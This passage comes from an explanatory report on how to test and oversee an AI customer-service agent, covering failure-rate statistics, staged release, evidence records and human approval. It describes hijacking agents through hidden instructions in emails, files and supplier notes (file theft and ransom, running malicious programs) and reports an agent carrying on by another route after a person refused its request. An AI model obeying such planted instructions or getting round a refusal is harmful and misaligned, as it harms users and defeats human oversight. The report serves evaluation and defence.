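A large number of runs doesn't guarantee that the runs are independent. Suppose the shop runs each of its six scenarios 50 times and sees no failures in 300 runs. The formula gives a bound of 1.0%. But if one in ten kinds of undue request fools the agent every time and the rest never do, the true failure rate is 10%. Six scenarios drawn at random would miss the bad kind 53% of the time, and running each one 50 times wouldn't change that.

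Survey researchers have a standard way to estimate how much information such groups of results contain. If there are $n$ runs in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are, the runs are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With $\rho = 0$, the shop's 300 runs are worth 300. With $\rho = 0.1$, they are worth about 51, and the bound rises to about 6%. With $\rho = 1$, they are worth six, and the bound is back at 39%. The shop can't estimate $\rho$ from its own results, because runs that all passed contain no information about whether failures cluster. The cautious choice is to use the number of scenarios as $n$.

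Near-duplicate scenarios cause the same problem. A program could turn one late-refund scenario into 300 by changing the customer's name, the product and the price. If the agent handles the first one correctly because it reads the purchase date, it will probably handle the other 299 correctly too. To find duplicates, a reader can group the scenarios by the rule that decides the correct answer and count the different situations.

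Ignoring dependence between tests usually makes the evidence look too strong. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares confidence calculated with and without the assumption of independence. In its examples, the two are close at first, but as passed tests accumulate, confidence based on independence keeps growing towards certainty. Under the most cautious calculation, confidence grows more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero, even though no test has failed. It falls because an extremely long run of passes is also what a tester would see if the tests mostly repeated one another.

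### Succeeding every time

Repeated runs of one scenario are still useful for measuring consistency, usually with pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs of the same task succeed. If each run independently has a 90% chance of success, pass^8 is $0.9^8$, or about 43%.

For a whole test set, pass^k is averaged over the tasks, and the average pass rate alone isn't enough to calculate it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has the same average pass rate, but its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is easier to manage because the company can give the kind of task it fails to staff.

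*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends reporting pass^k alongside pass@1, the expected result of a single run, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. The gap between pass@k and pass^k shows how much the agent's results vary from run to run.

The right measure depends on what happens after a failure. If a coding agent can run reliable tests on its work and try again, pass@k may be the relevant number. The shop can't reverse a wrongful refund as easily, so it needs the agent to refuse every request for a refund that isn't due. Customers can also ask again. If an agent refuses correctly in 98% of conversations and each attempt is independent, it has only about a 60% chance of refusing the same customer in all of 25 separate conversations.

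Testers also need repeated runs to compare versions of an agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that, at the typical level of random variation it measured, reliably detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. Bhardwaj estimates that it takes about 100 runs of a scenario to detect a 10-point drop in its pass rate. A company with 50 scenarios would need 5,000 runs after every change, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent. Bhardwaj proposes stopping each test as soon as the evidence is clear, which reduces the cost.

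### Failure rates from adversarial tests

A failure rate from an adversarial test depends on which scenarios the testers choose and how long they keep trying. Palia and colleagues treat such results as evidence about the testers' search. An attacker with more knowledge or time could get a different rate from the same agent.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that these rates can be misleading. An "attack success rate" is usually the share of the attacker's goals that are met, not the share of attacks that succeed, and researchers define success on a goal in different ways. In one comparison, a new attack method scored 89% against a model and an older method scored 31%. The new method generated 392 responses for each goal and selected the most promising one, while the older method generated only one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response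 in 392 is 98%. Much of the reported advantage could therefore come from the number of tries.

An attack success rate has a clear meaning only relative to a threat model, which for Chouldechova and colleagues specifies what counts as success, which goals attackers have and in what proportions, and what resources and information they can use. Even a well-defined rate isn't the frequency of harm in deployment, because that also depends on how often people try the attack. An attack that works 80% of the time causes about 800 wrongful refunds a month if 1,000 people try it on the shop each month, and none if nobody does.

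A test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, illustrates several of these points. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reported on attempts to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the emails, files and other data it reads. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in simulated workplaces with working tools. Each scenario gave the agent a legitimate task and counted as a hijacking if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

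Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every task had started with a 57% chance of success, 25 independent attempts at each would almost certainly have succeeded on all five. For the average to be only 80%, at least one task must have had a success rate of about 6% or less per attempt. The 57% average therefore combined easy and hard tasks, and trying each task once would have made the hardest look safer than it was against a persistent attacker.

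A single average also gives the five tasks equal weight, although their consequences differed greatly. The mildest task was sending a harmless email to a stranger. The most serious was stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The theft succeeded relatively rarely, but CAISI warns that its consequences are too serious to ignore. Downloading and running a malicious program succeeded often and was also highly consequential, because it could enable further attacks.

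The result also depended on whether the attackers had adapted to the model. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A team from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tested them on a separate set. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so the 11% rate measured only the model's resistance to existing attacks.

That model is now old, but the problem didn't end with it. About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always more resistant. The contest is good evidence that each model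 could be hijacked and some evidence about which were harder to hijack, but it can't show how often a shop's customers would succeed.

An unsuccessful search can also be valuable evidence. Kaur gives an illustrative case in which a testing procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. The procedure is therefore nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 harm-free trials to favor a harm rate of 0.05% over 0.1% as strongly. But if the procedure also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure is only weak evidence that a system is acceptable. Testers who report that they couldn't break an agent should therefore say how often the same methods have broken agents with known weaknesses.

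### Why testing can't establish extremely low failure rates

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. Aviation rules required some aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show before deployment that software met such a requirement.

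They assumed that testing was realistic and that no failures had occurred in $t_0$ hours. For an assessor with no earlier reason to trust or distrust the software, the chance that it would run for another $t$ hours without failing was

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. For an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, a system must first pass a billion hours of testing, which takes about 114,000 years. By the same formula, if the shop's agent handled 300 undue refund requests correctly, it would have about a 23% chance of getting through a month with 1,000 more without making a wrongful refund.

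Littlewood and Strigini's calculation allows for earlier evidence. Even so, they found that an assessor who wanted a median time to failure of a million hours, but would test for only 1,000 hours, would essentially have to believe that the system met that target before testing began.

The shop may be able to accept one wrongful $40 refund in every 1,000 requests for refunds that aren't due. Other permissions need much lower failure rates. Suppose a company gives coding agents 1,000 tasks a day and will accept one deleted production database in ten years. That is one failure in 3.65 million tasks, and it would take about 11 million test runs without a failure to support that rate under the rule of three.

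In a 2011 review of their argument, Littlewood and Strigini point out that faster computers make far longer simulated tests possible, but that doubts about the harness and the scorer then become more important. For the shop, simulating the customer in 2,995 conversations would cost between about $18 and $540 at the prices Jain and Sandhu measured, not counting the agent. Writing 2,995 different and realistic undue requests, and scoring them all correctly, would be much harder.

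Littlewood and Strigini also reject the claim that they set a fixed limit on the reliability claims that testing can support, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing is feasible.

### Evidence and controls beyond testing

One response is to stop relying on the agent for extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidelines for the UK nuclear industry that barred anyone from assuming safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed a lower failure rate had to have separate safety mechanisms. An enforced refund cap is a similar safeguard for the shop.

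The failure rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if their mistakes are independent. If the agent wrongly approves 1% of undue requests and a reviewer misses 1% of wrongful refunds, independence would mean that one undue request in 10,000 gets through. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than independence would imply, because some inputs were difficult for all of them. A forged receipt that fools the shop's agent may also fool a second language model reviewing its work. A rule that blocks every refund after the returns period unless staff approve it wouldn't depend on the receipt looking suspicious.

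Prior evidence can also strengthen a short test. If an earlier version of the agent has handled thousands of undue requests correctly, the shop has some reason to expect the same from the next version. But the shop also needs an argument that the change made the agent no worse, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. A track record of successful projects gives less support than people may expect. If a developer's last four agents all met a requirement, and there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of $(4+1)/(4+2)$, or 83%, that the fifth will meet it.

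After a failure has been fixed, it is more conservative to keep it in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing than to discard the earlier results and start again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 analysis by Littlewood and Wright for this finding. Suppose the shop's agent fails on its 20th undue request and the shop rewrites the prompt. If the shop started again, it would need 299 clean runs to get the 95% bound below 1%. If it kept the failure, it would need 453 more clean runs, for a total of 473. Even then, the bound may be too optimistic if the new prompt has introduced a worse fault.

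A staged release collects evidence from real requests while limiting the damage from failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version called "confidence bootstrapping", developed for self-driving vehicles. Each stage depends on a cautious prediction based on the safe operation so far, and more safe operation justifies a larger stage.

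The shop could first let the agent handle 50 undue requests, then 250, then the full 1,000 a month. The 39% bound from the six tests, if it applied, would allow up to about 20 wrongful refunds in the first stage. If there were none, the bound from those 50 requests would be 5.8%, or up to about 15 wrongful refunds in the second stage. If the second stage also had none, the bound from all 300 requests would be 1.0%, or up to about 10 wrongful refunds in the first full month. If the shop instead released the agent to everyone right after the six tests, the 39% bound would allow up to 393 wrongful refunds in that month.

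These calculations are valid only if monitoring finds the failures. Customers rarely complain about receiving money they weren't due, so the shop can't rely on complaints. Staff would have to check every refund in the early stages and a random sample later. They would also have to keep checking after the full release, because dishonest customers may learn how to get refunds they aren't due.

Staged release is a slow way to gather evidence about rare requests. With 50 account-closure requests a month, the shop would need six months without a failure to reach an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, and about five years to reach 0.1%. A 30-day delay before permanent deletion would protect customers from the first day, provided somebody noticed the mistake before the 30 days ended.

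## Writing down the claim that the evaluation supports

Suppose the shop's manager has to decide whether the agent may use all eight permissions without anyone approving its actions. The 97% pass rate isn't enough to decide this, because it combines different kinds of work and leaves out account closures. The manager needs a separate conclusion for each kind of work.

### One configuration, one claim, one decision

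Palia and colleagues propose recording such conclusions in a Transparency and Decision-Relevance Record. Each record covers one version of a product, one limited claim about it and one decision that depends on that claim. The full template has thirteen categories in five groups.

| Group | Categories | What the shop can enter now |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Proposed decision; required claim | Both, once the manager writes them down |
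| The system and its risks | System boundary; risk specification | The eight permissions and their worst uses, but no exact version |
| The test | Measurement construct; scenario population; execution protocol; scoring and adjudication; outcome verification | Who wrote the scenarios, the message limit and the mock refund tool, but nothing about scoring |
| The meaning of the result | Results and uncertainty; controls and residual risk; evidence transfer | 388 passes in 400 runs, but no argument that they apply to the live shop |
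| The conclusion | Decision synthesis | Nothing until the other entries are complete |

The "measurement construct" is the property that the test is supposed to measure, such as whether the agent refuses undue refunds.

The company should write down the decision and the claim before it runs the tests, which makes it harder to choose a claim afterwards to suit the score. After the tests, someone independent, or at least from another team, should challenge the reasoning. The company should record any serious disagreement and, if it goes ahead despite remaining doubts, name the person who accepted them.

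Reviewers then give the evidence one of five verdicts: supporting, partially supporting, not supporting, contradicting or indeterminate. Palia and colleagues don't define these precisely, but the differences are fairly clear in practice. A single wrongful refund contradicts the claim that the agent never pays one. Six correct refusals neither support nor contradict the claim that it pays at most 1% of undue requests. The evidence is indeterminate if a defect in the test makes the result impossible to interpret, for example if the scorer read the wrong database.

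The record is still untested, and Palia and colleagues want studies of whether it leads people to make narrower claims, notice unsupported ones, change their tests or controls, agree more often, or decide differently. They warn that it could become "compliance theater" if companies reward staff for filling in the form instead of for sound reasoning. To reduce this risk, they want important entries to link to evidence that a reviewer can inspect and "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable conclusion. They would also match the level of detail to how severe the possible harm is, so the shop wouldn't need to fill in thirteen categories for its help-page search.

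### A short record for the shop

The shop's test had 24 scenarios in which a refund was due, 6 in which it wasn't, and 370 that involved neither refunds nor account closures. The agent failed 12 scenarios, none of them among the 6, but the shop hasn't said how the failures divide between the other two groups. The agent may have passed all 24 scenarios in which a refund was due and 358 of the 370, or it may have failed as many as half of the 24.

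Strictly, four claims need four records. Most of the entries would be the same, so the table puts the important ones together.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent answers ordinary order questions correctly | At least 358 passes in 370 scenarios, with simulated customers and tidy records | Partially supporting |
| The agent pays refunds that are due | Between 12 and 24 passes in 24 scenarios, with a mock tool that moved no money | Indeterminate |
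| The agent pays at most 1% of refund requests that aren't due | 6 passes in 6 scenarios | Not supporting |
| The agent closes the right account, and only when the account holder asks | No scenarios | Not supporting |

The first verdict assumes that the scorer worked and that all 370 scenarios count as ordinary questions. If the shop can't explain how it scored them, that verdict should be "indeterminate" too. Someone could also argue for "indeterminate" on account closure, since the shop has no result to interpret, but the manager can't rely on the claim under either verdict.

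The narrowest claim the evidence supports is that the tested version passed at least 358 of 370 staff-written scenarios about matters other than refunds and closures, with simulated customers who each had one tidy record and sent at most ten messages. The manager still doesn't know how often the agent satisfies real customers, whether refunds would reach them, how the agent responds to someone who lies or persists, or whether the tested version is the one now running.

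Palia and colleagues end each record with a short statement that connects the evidence to the decision. For undue refunds, the shop's might read:

Six passes do not support the claim that the tested version of the agent pays at most 1% of requests for refunds that are not due. They also do not show how it treats customers who lie or persist. The shop needs the 1% claim to justify letting the agent pay refunds without approval, so it should limit or supervise refunds until it has better evidence. It should review this decision if the model, prompt, tools or returns policy changes.

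### Turning the gaps into choices

The shop can respond to these gaps by giving the agent less power, supervising it or collecting more evidence. Each option has a drawback and needs some evidence of its own.

Removing the agent's permission to close accounts is the easiest option. Staff would handle about 50 requests a month, which would take roughly eight hours at ten minutes each. The shop would no longer need to test the agent's judgement on closures, but someone should try to close a test account with the agent's credential, and by any other route open to the agent, to confirm that it can't close accounts. The shop also has to check that closure requests reach staff, which the original test couldn't show.

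A $500 cap in the payment system is also cheap, although customers who are due larger refunds would have to wait for staff. Testers can check the cap without running the agent, but it doesn't limit the number of wrongful refunds. At the upper bound of 393 a month, wrongful refunds of $500 each would cost $196,500 a month. Hsu and colleagues list caps on value, volume and speed, so the shop could also limit the total that the agent pays out in a day. However, if a batch of lamps were faulty, legitimate refunds could use up the day's limit.

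Writing the missing scenarios would test the agent's judgement directly. The 1% claim needs about 300 undue requests, which would take 75 hours to write and check at 15 minutes each. The scenarios also need a refund tool that can fail realistically and a scorer that reads the recorded payments. The agent may pay some of these requests, in which case the shop will still need one of the other options.

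Releasing the agent in stages would take months, and staff would have to check every early refund. The shop could start in shadow mode, in which the system records what the agent would have done while staff make the decisions. Shadow mode suits refunds better than closures, which are too rare to provide much evidence.

A sensible combination would be to remove account closure now, put the cap in the payment system, and have staff approve refunds while the shop writes the new scenarios. How well the approval step works depends on how carefully staff review the agent's proposals.

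### When people approve by reflex

An approval step can fail when the prompt leaves out information the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so a prompt that shows only these gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

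The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
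| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising that information was too uncertain to establish with 20 people per group, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse at work, where unsafe requests are much rarer than the one in two used in the study and reviewers have less reason to expect them.

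For the shop, a prompt that says "Refund $40?" is too short, because staff also need the purchase date, the returns policy and any earlier refunds on the order. If the agent proposes 3,000 refunds a month and the study's times apply, staff would spend about 28 hours a month reviewing them with the best prompt and 14 with the shortest one.

Letting people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action individually let through about 40% of the excessive actions. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and let through about 60%.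 They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group. A firm rule that blocks late refunds would make the shop safer than asking a busy employee about each one.

People also switch approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. It attributes 80 of them partly to users who had approved all actions in advance, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, and 31 to prompts that didn't make the action's effect clear. These counts cover only reported problems, so they don't show how often approval fails overall.

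A long run of approvals is weak evidence that the agent's proposals were good. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The shop should also check whether the agent can get around a refusal.

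The shop can test its reviewers with the planted proposals that Hsu and colleagues suggest. If staff catch all 30 planted refunds, the 95% upper bound on the share they miss is still about 10%, even if the planted cases resemble real ones. Hsu and colleagues don't yet know whether the results predict how reviewers handle unusual cases, and they say staff need protections so that managers don't use the tests to punish individuals.

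### When the result expires

A later change to the agent or its setting can make a result out of date. Hsu and colleagues would have companies list in advance which changes cancel a result, which call for partial retesting and which don't matter. The shop's list might begin like this:

| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier releases a new version | All scenarios |
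| Tool | The agent can now issue gift cards | The new tool, alone and together with each of the eight existing permissions |
| Credential | The agent's login can now edit prices | The permission list and every enforced limit |
| Data source | Customers can now attach files | Hidden instructions and leaks of personal data |
| User group | The shop starts selling to businesses | The mix of requests, the size of orders and the simulated customers |

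Changes to the prompt, harness or safeguards also belong on the list. A new returns policy does too, because it may change the correct answer to some scenarios even if the agent stays the same. How much of the evaluation to repeat is a matter of judgement, and Hsu and colleagues still treat it as an open research question.

The result should also have an expiry date, because customers' behaviour can change even when the system stays the same. Hsu and colleagues mention the option of cancelling a result automatically after a set number of days unless the company confirms it with fresh information. A list and a date are of little use to the shop unless it knows which version it tested.

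### Asserted, validated and verified evidence

The manager also needs to know who produced the evidence and whether anyone tested the agent. The Agent Reliability Profile, the standard deployment description used earlier, has three levels that distinguish these cases.

| Level | Basis | What the company may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | Its own documents and settings | This is what it believes it has deployed | That anyone has tested it |
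| 2, validated | Its own tests of the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the conditions tested | That the evidence is independent |
| 3, verified | The same kind of tests, run by a qualified outside assessor | The same, confirmed by someone else | That the agent is better or worse than another company's |

The shop ran 400 scenarios but doesn't reach Level 2, which requires signed inputs and a process others can reproduce, because it can't identify the version it tested. Its list of permissions could qualify for Level 1 if a named person vouched for it. Hsu and colleagues would also mark the source of each entry as measured, taken from the system's settings, taken from a document, stated by the owner, or absent. For instance, the $500 limit comes from the prompt, but the settings show no cap on the payment credential. With the sources marked, a reader can see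 at once that the two disagree.

Level 3 adds independence but not necessarily better coverage. An outside assessor who ran the shop's 400 scenarios would still learn nothing about account closure. There are also no rules yet for who counts as a qualified assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest. At every level, some evidence has to come from the company, because only its own approval logs can show whether staff really review what they approve.

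### What developers publish about their agents

A shop that buys its agent may hope to rely on the supplier's tests. In February 2026, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, reported on how much developers had published about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. Only four of the agents had a system card, a detailed report on testing and safety, that covered the agent itself and not just its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. These come from just three companies. (One of the paper's own case studies counts two such cards, but its main findings consistently give four.)

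The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. By contrast, nine agents had published scores on ability tests. According to the AI Agent Index website, only 4 of the 13 agents with the most autonomy came with any safety evaluation of the agent.

The gaps were largest for business products, the category closest to the shop's agent. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66% of the safety entries on business agents, compared with 44% for chat agents. For example, HubSpot's agent builder had security certifications, and an outside security firm had tested it, but the public documents didn't include the test's method or results.

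The index covers only public information, so a customer may be able to get more under a confidentiality agreement. Some of the developers may have published results since December 2025. In Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026), Staufer says evaluations should be specific to the setting where people use an agent, and that this is very hard and rarely happens outside the largest AI companies. Even a good system card wouldn't cover the shop's returns policy, credentials or customers, so the shop would still need its own tests.

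### Blank and withheld fields

An empty field can mean that nobody did the test, that somebody did it but didn't report it, or that the question doesn't apply. Staufer and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by writing "None found" when they could find no public information, "None" when they had confirmed that something didn't exist, and "Not applicable" when the question was irrelevant. Palia and colleagues similarly allow "not assessed" and "withheld", but don't allow a blank without an explanation.

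The files show that the shop's test had no account-closure scenarios, so that entry is "none". The entry for evaluation awareness should be "none found" until someone asks the testers. A blank isn't evidence that the agent passed or failed. If the testers can't or won't fill it in, the manager should decide as if nobody had done the test.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. Transcripts may contain customers' personal data, a description of an unfixed weakness could help attackers, and publishing the test scenarios could let developers train a model on the answers. Palia and colleagues want the company to give its reason and explain how the omission limits outside scrutiny. The company can usually still publish its methods, versions, exclusions and overall results, and show the sensitive material to authorised reviewers. Hsu and colleagues add that a company can publish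 a cryptographic fingerprint of a confidential file so that a reviewer can later check whether the file has changed.

The shop could therefore keep the wording of its hidden-instruction scenarios secret while reporting how many there were, which permissions they targeted and how often the agent obeyed them. The shop would find it much harder to justify withholding the number of undue refund requests, the version of the model or the fact that the refund tool was a mock. Disclosing these details wouldn't expose a customer or help an attacker much, and without them the manager can't tell what the 97% refers to.
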